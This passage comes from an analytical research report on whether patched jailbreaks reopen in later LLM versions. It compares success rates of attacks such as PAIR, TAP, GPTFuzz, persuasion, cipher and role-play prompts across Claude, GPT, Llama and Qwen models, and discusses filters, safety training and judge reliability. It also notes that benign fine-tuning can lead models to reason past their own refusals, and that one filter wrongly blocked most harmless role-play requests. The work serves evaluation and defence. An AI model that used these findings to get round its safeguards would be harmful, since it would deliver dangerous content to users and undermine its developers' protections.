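| Persuasion in one message | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
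| Tree search (TAP) | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Static attacks | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

An automated scorer first picked out apparent successes, which were confirmed as jailbreaks if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other judges, so confirmation usually required all four of them to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate for persuasion and tree search however many votes Franco required. Fable 5.1 had the highest when at least three judges had to agree, and Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two were enough.

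The main problem is that Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which was tested some months after the other two models. Qwen3.8-27B replaced Qwen3-32B, and better-written attacks could have made persuasion more successful even if Anthropic had changed nothing. Franco acknowledges this, and says that the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Franco also argues that the new attacker can't fully explain the results, since a stronger attacker should have helped all attacks about equally. Persuasion gained far more than tree search, and Franco puts the gap for tree search at exactly zero once empty replies are left out. The study's own table doesn't support that figure, since it lists 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. It is also doubtful that a stronger attacker would help all attacks equally, because tree search can correct a poorly written prompt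 after the target refuses, while persuasion has only one try and so depends more on how well the attacker writes.

The child safety results are better evidence that Fable 5.1 itself must have changed, at least in how it handles these requests. Under tree search, their success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. These results don't show how much of the rise in persuasion came from the model.

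Empty replies, which can't count as harmful, complicate the comparison further. Fable 5 returned text in only 56.1% of the persuasion and tree search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Without the empty replies, tree search succeeded almost equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.13%) and Fable 5 (9.74%), so Fable 5's apparent advantage there came mostly from not responding. Persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 (0.69%) than on Opus 4.8 (3.07%) or Fable 5.1 (9.50%).

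It isn't clear whether Franco's tests included Anthropic's classifiers, the separate filters that can block a prompt or response. The study used a hosted gateway and didn't set out to model a finished product's safeguards, such as output filters and monitoring. But filters on Anthropic's side may still have acted on the requests, as one did in Failure First's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Franco doesn't explain the empty replies. If filters produced them, some of the differences between versions came from the filters, not the models.

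Results for single subjects come even closer to a reopening. In about 730 attempts per model, persuasion succeeded on cybersecurity requests 51 times on Opus 4.8, never on Fable 5, and nine times on Fable 5.1. The rise from zero to nine is unlikely to be luck, so either the model or the attacker probably caused it. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show which, but Franco hasn't done this.

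Other holes stayed closed. Combining persuasion with tree search got Opus 4.8 to help develop software exploits in 21.9% of attempts, but did not work on either Fable model in any attempt.

The static attacks would have made a cleaner test because they apply the same transformation regardless of the attacker model. They had almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, so the study can't show whether any of them started working again.

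### Claims about GPT-5

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one attack's success rates on a longer series of OpenAI models. By these figures, the hole closed and reopened twice: the attack succeeded in 14.9% of attempts on GPT-4.1, 0% on GPT-5, 4.2% on GPT-5.1, 0% on GPT-5.2 and 1.7% on GPT-5.4.

The evidence for the second reopening is very weak. The 1.7% is three successes in 172 attempts, and the 170 failed attempts on GPT-5.2 can't rule out a true rate of about 2%. The seven successes on GPT-5.1 are better evidence, but all the attempts used the same five harmful requests, so a change in how the model treated one or two of them could have produced the result. In another of the paper's tests, which used 20 different requests, the attack succeeded in 24.0% of attempts on GPT-5.4. Five requests are too few to establish a reopening when the success rate depends so much on which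 requests are chosen.

SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), published the day after GPT-5's release, made the more widely reported claim that GPT-5 was less secure than GPT-4o. SPLX sells security testing for AI systems, as well as the "prompt hardening" that the test evaluated. The company ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), with a basic one, and with its own hardened one.

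With the hardened prompt, GPT-5 scored 55 and GPT-4o scored 97. These overall scores combine security with harmful content, false statements and "business alignment", which includes whether a company's chatbot promotes a competitor, so they are not jailbreak success rates. On security alone, GPT-5 scored 55.40 and GPT-4o scored 94.40, but that category also includes other attacks, such as attempts to extract private data.

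Some of the scores are hard to explain. GPT-4o's security score was 81.95 with no system prompt and 52.37 with the basic one, so adding safety instructions apparently made it much less secure. SPLX doesn't comment on this, and its report doesn't give the weights behind the overall scores or the number of jailbreaks among the scenarios.

Other evidence favors GPT-5. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports a 14.3% success rate on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-5. Microsoft said its own testers had found GPT-5 to have one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so it isn't a neutral source either. When asked about SPLX's findings, OpenAI said it had tested GPT-5 with StrongREJECT.

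CyberScoop also wrote that researchers had found weaknesses in GPT-5 that developers had already patched in older models. That would mean GPT-5 had reopened closed holes, but the article doesn't identify an attack that an older model had blocked. One of its examples, the Echo Chamber technique, had been public for only about two months when OpenAI released GPT-5.

### The candidate cases compared

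In the table below, a "regression" is a clear rise between two versions in the success of an attack that had never failed, or that nobody had tested on an earlier version. "Unproven" cases lack a fair comparison or enough data. Even a clear regression may be an accident of training rather than the loss of a specific fix, since Chang and colleagues found that only 151 of 3,212 prompts worked reliably on every model they compared.

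| Attack and versions | Success rates in order | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRA on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 36.7%, 1.7%, 15.0% | Reopened, on a small sample | Same prompts and judge, but only 60 questions and three separate models |
| GPTFuzz on GPT-3.5, November 2023 to January 2024 | 43.8%, 75.0% | Regression | The attack still worked in November |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5, November 2023 to January 2024 | 63.7%, 76.9% | Regression | The attack still worked in November, and the rise is modest |
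| GPTFuzz on GPT-4, January to April 2024 | 46.3%, 86.3% | Regression | The attack still worked in January |
| PAIR on GPT-4 (April 2024) and GPT-4o (May 2024) | 36.6%, 89.4% | Regression | The attack still worked on GPT-4, and the attacker model may have changed |
| PAIR on the small base models of Llama 1, 2 and 3 | 75.8%, 11.2%, 65.0% | Unproven | Base models have no safeguards to reopen |
| TAP on the safety-tuned 70B models of Llama 2 and 3 | 43.1%, 53.1% | Unproven | The rise could be chance |
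| Adaptive attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 0.1%, 84.9% | Regression | No test on an earlier version |
| PAIR on Qwen 1.5, 2 and 2.5, 72B | 65.2%, 84.4%, 85.1% | Regression | The attack worked on every version |
| CodeChameleon on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 15.0%, 38.3% | Regression | The attack had never stopped working |
| Persuasion on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 3.00%, 0.42%, 7.63% | Unproven | A different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 |
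| Example-based attack on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 14.9%, 0%, 4.2% | Unproven | Only five harmful requests |
| SPLX's mixed attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5 | No success rates; overall scores of 97 and 55 | Unproven | A vendor's combined score, with only two versions |

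## Why do old jailbreaks stop working, and why do some come back?

Outsiders can only infer why a jailbreak stops working or comes back on a closed model, because providers rarely document what they changed between versions. Liu and colleagues point out that OpenAI makes some updates without notifying users. But different changes should produce different results when a tester replays a prompt, rewords it or regenerates the attack. The table lists the results to expect from three changes that could stop a jailbreak and three that could bring one back.

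| Change | Replay | Reworded replay | Regenerated attack | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter recognizes the template | Fails | Often works | Works about as often as before | No change |
| The model trains on collected jailbreaks | Fails | Fails if it resembles the training examples | Works if it finds a different technique | Little change |
| The model gets better at refusing in general | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Works less often | More refusals |
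| A new version drops the filter | Works again | Works with or without the filter | Little change | No change |
| Later training weakens refusals | Works again | Works again | Works more often | Fewer refusals |
| The model can follow harder instructions | Works if the prompt was too difficult before | Works if the prompt was too difficult before | Works more often if the attack is complicated | Little change |

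One update can include several of these changes, and random differences in training also affect which prompts work. A pattern of results that fits an explanation therefore supports it but does not prove it.

### Filters that recognize the template

A developer can leave the model as it is and put a filter in front of it. The main advantage is that developers can update a small filter much more often than they can retrain the model. Piet, Chow and colleagues explain in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a leading language model is so slow and expensive that its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

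Piet and colleagues also measured how quickly a filter goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023, drawing partly on Shen and colleagues' archive. A filter trained on only the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week, using its own classifications of new prompts as labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% when they allowed it to block 0.1% of harmless prompts.

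Without retraining, the filter still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months, so it must have learned more than a list of texts. A similar filter could have stopped some of the templates that users posted after the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 came out. However, the test was easier than real use. Piet and colleagues sampled many of the jailbreaks from JailbreakChat in proportion to their votes, so popular old templates could keep reappearing. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around the filter.

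Piet and colleagues built a second filter that doesn't depend on a jailbreak's wording. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, combines it with other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them, so it should still catch a reworded jailbreak that works. When both filters could wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts, this one missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly retrained filter. But it caught some automatically optimized attacks that the other filter had missed.

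GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was inside a jailbreak template, which is the best evidence that it was recognizing the templates. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found a similar problem in a commercial filter from the Chinese company Sangfor. The filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. One of the harmless requests asked the model to play a Roman fire chief directing an evacuation.

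The 66.9% probably exaggerates how often the filter blocked ordinary role-play, because many of the harmless test prompts were chosen from those Sangfor's filter had wrongly blocked. Even so, after further training on both harmful and harmless role-play, the filter had clearly and largely stopped blocking requests just because they involved role-play. It blocked only 1.7% of the harmless requests and caught 97.7% of the harmful ones, hardly more than before.

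### Training on collected jailbreaks

Developers can also teach the model itself to refuse known jailbreaks by adding them to its safety training, as the Tülu 3 recipe does. Developers of commercial models plausibly do the same, but this is only a guess, like Unit 42's suggestion about DAN.

Replaying an old jailbreak can't show whether this training or a filter blocked it, and testing the template with a harmless question may not show this either. If every training example puts a harmful question inside a template, the model can learn to refuse the template regardless of the question. Ming and colleagues avoided this by writing roughly equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests in each new form. GPT-3.5's refusal to do sums could therefore have come from safety training that lacked such harmless examples.

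GPT-3.5's protection seems to have arrived snapshot by snapshot, as new training does. This timing is a better clue, and it slightly favors training over a filter as the explanation, although OpenAI could also have attached a filter to particular snapshots.

How well this training works against reworded prompts depends on how varied the examples are. For each jailbreak technique, Ming and colleagues had language models rewrite requests in many ways. They trained Sangfor's filter on the results, then tested it on published attacks of the same kind that weren't in the training data. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report.

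| Technique | Published attack | Caught before training on the technique | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | CC-BOS | 60% | 89% |
| Role-play | DeepInception | 80% | 96% |
| Disguise as a mathematical problem | LogicBreak | 63% | 86% |

Training on varied examples can therefore block more than the texts a developer has collected. Sangfor's filter is not a chat model, but a chat model could learn from the same kind of examples. Ming and colleagues didn't let an attacker search for new prompts against the patched filter, so their results give little evidence about regenerated attacks.

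### Broader refusal and its cost

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that safety training can weaken several attacks at once. They trained Qwen 2 7B on about 20,000 safety examples. The lower part of the table shows the model's accuracy on five ordinary language tasks, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when asked directly | 31.2% | 81.2% |
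| Refusals under GPTFuzz | 13.7% | 43.8% |
| Refusals under PAIR | 16.9% | 86.3% |
| Refusals under TAP | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| Deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2) | 83.8% | 52.2% |
| Judging how two sentences relate logically (MNLI) | 57.7% | 38.3% |
| Deciding whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 52.4% | 38.2% |
| Deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 1.9% | 17.2% |
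| Deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 5.3% | 16.8% |

The model refused more often both when asked directly and when attacked. The rise in refusals of direct questions is the best sign that it had learned more than to recognize particular attacks, but that rise isn't enough evidence on its own. Newer Qwen models also refused more direct questions than older ones, yet they were generally no harder to jailbreak.

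Safety training helped least against GPTFuzz, although GPTFuzz starts from human-written templates and should be the easiest of the three to recognize. After training, PAIR and TAP got fewer answers than direct questions did. That would be unsurprising if Liu and colleagues reused prompts developed against the original model, but they don't say whether they ran the searches again. If they didn't, the experiment shows how well safety training stops old and reworded prompts, but not new attacks.

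According to Liu and colleagues' table, the trained model got much worse on three of the five tasks: SST-2, QQP and MNLI. On SST-2, which has only two possible answers, it did barely better than guessing. Their text lists QNLI instead of MNLI among the three, but the table shows that QNLI improved.

The scores on RTE and QNLI are hard to interpret. Both tasks have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50%. The original model's scores of 1.9% and 5.3% must therefore reflect something other than poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues say that Qwen models sometimes failed to give the exact label the scoring required. Some of the losses on the other tasks could also come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

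Liu and colleagues ran this experiment to help explain why the November snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks well but did badly on other tasks. They suspected the cause was new safety systems that OpenAI had described that month. But the page they cite is an announcement of GPTs, the custom chatbots that users can build, and may be unrelated to the snapshot. The Qwen result makes a trade-off plausible, but they didn't train a second copy on 20,000 harmless examples, so it is unclear whether the losses came from the safety content or would have followed from any narrow training.

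### One filter after six patches

If new safety training can damage other abilities, a new patch might also damage an older one. Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's filter through six patches between April and June 2026. Each patch dealt with a threat that had got past the filter. Three of the threats were jailbreak techniques, and the other three were harmful subjects that the filter had never learned to recognize.

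The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when the filter misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat, in order of patching | Before its patch | After its patch | Lowest after later patches | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
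| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Disguise as a mathematical problem | 68.7 | 97.0 | No later patch | 97.0 |

None of the six holes reopened, and no score fell more than 1.5 points below its level just after the patch.

Ming and colleagues credit their training method. For each new version of the filter, they retrain the same base model on the examples kept from every threat so far, rather than patching the previous version. They then test the new version on the earlier threats and don't release it if it loses more than five points on any of them.

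Even though the training data included all the old examples, the first attempt at the role-play patch lowered scores on all four earlier threats by about 1.5 to 2 points. A second round of training, which gave extra weight to the filter's remaining mistakes, recovered most or all of the loss. The study doesn't include a version trained only on the newest threat, so it can't show how much the old examples reduced the loss.

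Sangfor sells the filter, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. Most of the test prompts come from its customers' traffic. The company says the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a rare language, and two attempts to fix the problem failed.

A developer of a large chat model can't easily copy this method. Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters, and retraining it takes about six hours on eight graphics processors. Retraining a leading model from its base for every new jailbreak would take far more computing power, so developers have a reason to build on the previous version, even though this may weaken some of its earlier training.

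### A filter lost between snapshots

A new snapshot could be easier to jailbreak simply because its developer removed or loosened a filter. The developer might do this because the filter blocked too many harmless requests, as Sangfor's did with role-play. Archived templates that the filter used to block would work again, and harmless questions placed inside them would also get through. Prompts that already avoided the filter would do no better than before.

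There is no direct evidence that this happened to any of the re-tested models. The closest match is the template-based GPTFuzz, which recovered much more than PAIR or TAP on the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4. But the same pattern would appear without any filter change if OpenAI had left collected jailbreaks out of a snapshot's training data.

### Later training that weakens refusals

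There is much better experimental evidence that new training can undo old safety training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model (training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) can make it less safe even when the examples are harmless. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), other researchers have since found the same effect in the Mistral 7B models. The paper also cites Qi and colleagues' later explanation that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response, and that further training can easily change those words.

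A version's resistance to jailbreaks may depend partly on what its developer trained it on last. Ung and colleagues, whose work the same paper cites, trained models on safety and on another task, and safety declined more when the other task came second. In Liu and colleagues' Qwen experiment, safety training came last, and performance on several ordinary tasks declined.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the problem as forgetting, in which new training disturbs parameters that matter for safe behavior. Two recent studies show that a model can stop refusing while still recognizing harm, or reason its way past a refusal.

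*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning them on specially selected harmless recordings raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models could still detect harmful requests, but the training had suppressed their refusals.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. After training on harmless reasoning problems, the models became more compliant and sometimes wrote reasoning that made a harmful request seem less harmful, even with no jailbreak in the prompt. A small amount of safety training in the same reasoning style largely fixed this.

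These findings matter for commercial updates because companies now train models in many stages. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that every round of updating a deployed model can erode what earlier rounds established. A typical update may not, because a company can mix old safety examples into its new training and test for lost safety behavior before release, as Sangfor does with its filter.

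If an update has weakened refusals in general, old prompts, paraphrases and new attacks should all work better, and the model should also answer more harmful questions asked directly, without a jailbreak. The audio results suggest that a model may stop refusing harmful requests while still recognizing them as harmful, so asking it whether a request is harmful won't show whether it would refuse.

### Models that can follow harder instructions

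An old jailbreak may also have failed because the model couldn't follow it, as with some of the small models that Huang and colleagues tested. A more capable successor may be able to follow it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, put harmless biology questions into 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, and measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost. The least capable model lost about a third of its normal accuracy on average, while the most capable lost less than a tenth. Ciphers accounted for much of the difference, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

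The study measures how much ability a model retains when jailbroken, not whether it refuses. All the questions were harmless, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The models differed in size as well as age, so the study did not re-test successive versions of one model. It does show that a difficult jailbreak format gives capable models less protection, so their developers have to rely more on refusals and filters.

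Greater ability can help with those too. GPT-5.2, for example, decoded Failure First's harmful requests and then refused them. A model that could read only part of the text would have had less reason to refuse, but it would also have been less likely to give a useful answer.

Capability explains new vulnerabilities more easily than returning ones. If a jailbreak was too difficult for the older model, it never worked there, so it can't have come back. Capability could explain a return only if it fell in one version and recovered in the next. This doesn't fit the return of DRA, which nearly stopped working on GPT-4o even though GPT-4o was more capable than GPT-3.5.

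### What best explains the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 regressions

GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot followed instructions worse than the snapshots before and after it. Better instruction-following could explain why GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP all became more effective again in January, while the model still refused direct questions.

Losing a template filter could explain the large rise for GPTFuzz, but not the smaller rises for PAIR and TAP, which don't use templates. Better instruction-following therefore fits the results best, but it may not be the whole explanation, because GPTFuzz gained more than twice as much as PAIR or TAP.

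Greater ability is unlikely to have caused the regression in the April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4, because that snapshot was the weakest of the four on most of Liu and colleagues' classification tests. On MNLI with worked examples, its accuracy was 68.5%, down from 85.9% for the January snapshot.

Somewhat weaker refusals would explain why the snapshot answered more direct questions and why PAIR and TAP succeeded slightly more often. GPTFuzz's success rate rose much more, which suggests a loss of protection against familiar templates as well, whether that protection came from a filter or from training.

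The rise in persuasion attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 cannot be analyzed in the same way, because a newer model wrote the attacks on that version.

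## How can a real change between versions be told from noise?

When a jailbreak works on one version and fails on the next, the developer may have blocked it. The result could also come from chance in the test, a change of judge, or random differences between training runs. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of those training differences by building models that differed almost only by chance and comparing which jailbreaks worked on each.

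### Same training, different jailbreaks

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which includes safety training, both involve randomness. A model's weights start as random numbers, and its training examples come in random order.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of training text. They made two versions of each model using the same post-training but shuffling the examples differently, for a total of 150. They sent each version 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and counted a response as a success unless a judge labeled it a refusal.

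The table compares pairs of these models. The carry-over rate again covers reliable prompts, those that succeed at least 90% of the time. A complete reversal is a prompt that succeeds at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of success rates | Carry-over rate | Complete reversals, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 0.0004% |
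| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 0.21% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 0.39% |

About two in five of the prompts that worked reliably on one model did not work reliably on another with the same data and safety training, even though nobody had patched anything. Also changing the data made little further difference. Some of the difference between the most closely matched models is sampling noise, because a prompt with a true success rate near 90% can fall on either side of the reliability threshold in 20 tries.

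Across twelve models from one data recipe, 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7%) were reliable on every model. Across 75 models covering all 25 recipes, only 0.5% of prompts were reliable on every model. These shares are small partly because a prompt has to be reliable on so many models to count, so the carry-over rate is a better guide for comparing two versions.

Repeating a training run didn't fully reproduce its weaknesses either. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with the same starting numbers and the same order of examples, though small uncontrolled differences in the processors' arithmetic remained. After post-training, models from these matching runs had an average correlation of 0.844, not far above the 0.811 for separate runs.

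### What a vanished jailbreak can prove

If an old jailbreak prompt stops working on a new version, that alone doesn't prove the developer patched it. When a developer pretrains a new model for the next version, some old prompts will probably stop working reliably even if the safety training is the same. Fewer should stop working if the developer keeps the same pretrained model and only repeats the post-training. Developers rarely say which they did.

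However, the size of the fall can help distinguish a real change from noise. The study's figures imply that about 22% of prompts were reliable on a typical model. On a model from another pretraining run with the same data, 39% of those prompts dropped below the 90% threshold, but only about 0.5% dropped to 10% or less. A fall from 95% to 5% therefore probably has a cause other than an accident of training, which could easily explain a fall from 95% to 70%.

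Complete reversals may be more common than these figures suggest, because the judge often labeled refusals as answers. A prompt that a model always refused could therefore appear to work some of the time. The judge's labels gave an average success rate of 52.8%, which the researchers corrected to 27.8% after checking a sample. The main result doesn't depend on the judge, since two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses themselves and again found that models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely.

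Average success rates vary less than results for single prompts. A model's average was typically about 3.4 percentage points from the average for its data recipe, so two models with the same recipe would typically differ by about 5 points. The success rate of the 55 templates that Shen and colleagues tested fell from 67.1% to 10.3% between two GPT-3.5 snapshots, which is far too large a drop to be explained by this kind of variation.

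Results for a single attack need more caution. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the same template out of 91 was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed on the second about a quarter of the time. DRA's recovery from 1.7% on GPT-4o to 15.0% on GPT-4.1 could therefore be due to chance differences in training, even if it wasn't due to chance in the test.

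An accidental change still matters to users, because the newer model is easier to attack. More tries per prompt can confirm the difference but can't show whether the developer intended it.

Even a large fall in success rate across many prompts doesn't show that the developer targeted those prompts. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the first part of post-training with the same number from other public datasets. Both sets had the same number of refusals of harmful prompts. The average success rate on models from the main data recipe fell from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had predicted a rise.

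The new safety data also changed which prompts worked. The correlation between models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data was only 0.558. Nearly all of the shift was on prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset whose training examples were in the original safety data but not in the replacement. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was 0.821. A general change of safety data can therefore look like a patch on one collection of prompts and barely affect results on another.

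### From small models to commercial ones

All of these models are tiny by current standards. The largest have 1 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 in models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 in those with 300 million, and 0.171 in those with 1 billion. The effect was a little smaller in the largest models, but three sizes are too few to predict the effect in models a thousand times larger.

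Commercial versions also differ for reasons other than chance. A developer may change the data, model size and training method, all of which could lower the carry-over rate. But training every version on the same collected jailbreaks, or putting the same filter in front of them, would make their results more alike. It is hard to say which effect is stronger.

The small models were also much easier to jailbreak. Huang and colleagues' attacks succeeded on GPT-5.2 only 5.3% of the time on average, so few prompts may work reliably enough on such a model to carry over. The 60% carry-over rate therefore doesn't predict what share of prompts would carry over from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

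Tests of commercial models need a baseline too. Anyone who claims that a patch removed a jailbreak has to know how many jailbreaks would have disappeared through retraining alone. Outsiders can't measure that on a closed model, but the developer could post-train the same pretrained model twice and compare the results. In the study, post-training a 1-billion-parameter model took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with 745 for pretraining one.

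### A flat average can hide reopened jailbreaks

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts on three versions of a model, and 60 succeed on version 1, 15 on version 2 and 15 on version 3. Judging by these totals, the developer seems to have fixed most of the problem in version 2, and nothing seems to have changed in version 3. The table shows one set of results that would produce these totals.

| Prompts | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Result |
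|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Works | Works | Works | Never blocked |
| 7 | Works | Works | Fails | Blocked in version 3 |
| 5 | Works | Fails | Works | Reopened |
| 40 | Works | Fails | Fails | Blocked in version 2 |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Works | New |
| 38 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Never worked |

Of the 15 prompts that work on version 3, eight also worked on version 2, five worked on an earlier version but failed on version 2, and two had never worked before. Seven prompts that worked on version 2 now fail. The success rate therefore stayed at 15%, even though 14 prompts gave a different result on version 3 than on version 2.

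A developer who saw only the average would have no reason to look for a lost fix. Testers should therefore follow each prompt across all versions and publish how many prompts show each pattern of results. However, results for single prompts are much noisier than the average.

### Luck can look like a reopening

Now suppose that a prompt works on 30% of tries on every version. The tester tries it five times on each of three versions and counts it as working if any try succeeds. The chance that it fails all five times on one version is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The chance that it works on version 1, fails on version 2 and works on version 3 is

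0.83 × 0.17 × 0.83 ≈ 0.12.

The prompt therefore looks reopened about 12% of the time, even though nothing has changed. If all 100 prompts in the previous example were like this one, the tester would expect about 12 false reopenings, compared with the five in the table.

More tries alone don't solve this. With 20 tries per version, the error for this prompt falls below 0.1%, but a prompt that works on only 5% of tries would look reopened 15% of the time. The problem is counting a prompt as working after a single success, because for any number of tries there is some success rate at which that rule often gives the wrong answer.

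A better rule leaves a gap between "works" and "blocked". The tester could make 20 tries and count a prompt as working if at least ten succeed, blocked if at most two succeed, and undecided otherwise. An unchanged prompt would then look reopened less than once in 4,000 tests, whatever its true success rate. However, many prompts would remain undecided. A prompt that works 30% of the time would be undecided on about 92% of versions.

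These calculations assume that the tries are independent. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so 20 tries may provide little more information than one. One check is to test a single version three times as if it were three versions. Any reopenings that appear must be false, because the model has not changed.

### Judges that count empty answers

A judge can also make a false change appear or hide a real one. Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse, which can be misleading. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's reported 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the responses they got were vacuous or incoherent.

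"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" had five people label each of 1,361 responses and compared the labels with automated judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge that searched for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average. It also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

The StrongREJECT judge scores a refusal as zero and any other response as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. Its scores were only 0.01 too high on average. Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which helps explain why so many responses that weren't refusals were useless.

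A judge that only checks for refusals can miss a real increase in danger between versions. If the old version responded to a jailbreak with nonsense and the new one responds with a working answer, each response counts as a success. The opposite error is just as easy to make, as when Failure First's keyword classifier misclassified GPT-5.2's long refusals as compliance.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer judges on the same human-labeled responses. One of the two test sets was the 330 responses that Huang and colleagues had used to check JailMeter, of which 73 were successful jailbreaks. The table shows three of the judges, with counts calculated from Mu's reported scores.

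| Judge | Marked as successful | Wrongly accepted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 15 | 8 |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 30 | 18 |

JADES, which splits a harmful question into parts and scores the answer to each, did best on both test sets. The three judges' totals look similar, but JailbreakBench's judge got 48 individual responses wrong and JADES got 16 wrong. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average, but not when a tester follows individual prompts.

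JailbreakBench's judge wrongly counted about 12% of failed attempts as successes. With that error rate, a true fall in success from 20% to 2% would look like a fall from 24% to 13%. Under the 20-try rule, if the errors were random, a prompt that never worked would still get three or more "successes" about 42% of the time and so wouldn't count as blocked. The judge would make fewer errors on a version that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to recognize, so its error rate can change from one version to the next.

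The same judge can also give different results when it runs on a different model. Huang and colleagues' figures imply that StrongREJECT accepted about 26 of these 330 responses. When Mu ran StrongREJECT's scoring instructions on a version of Qwen3.8-27B, the judge accepted about 80. The two tests may also have used different variants of StrongREJECT. Either way, the judge's name isn't enough to reproduce a result.

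### Models that change or disappear

A jailbreak test can involve a target model, a judge model and, for methods such as PAIR, an attacker model. Using an alias is a risk for any of them. If the provider moves the judge's alias to a new snapshot, the measured success rate against an unchanged target can rise or fall. Souly and colleagues warn that results from a judge hosted by a provider may not be reproducible for this reason, and have released a small version of their judge that researchers can run on their own graphics card.

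Naming a dated snapshot keeps the model the same, but the filters around it can still change, so the missing test dates in Shen and colleagues' study mattered. Testing both versions over the same days, and alternating between them, avoids this problem.

The old version can be re-tested only while it is still available. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's newest models with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google no longer offers, so it had to reuse another group's results for the old models. That was reasonable in this case because the study scored computer code by running fixed tests on it.

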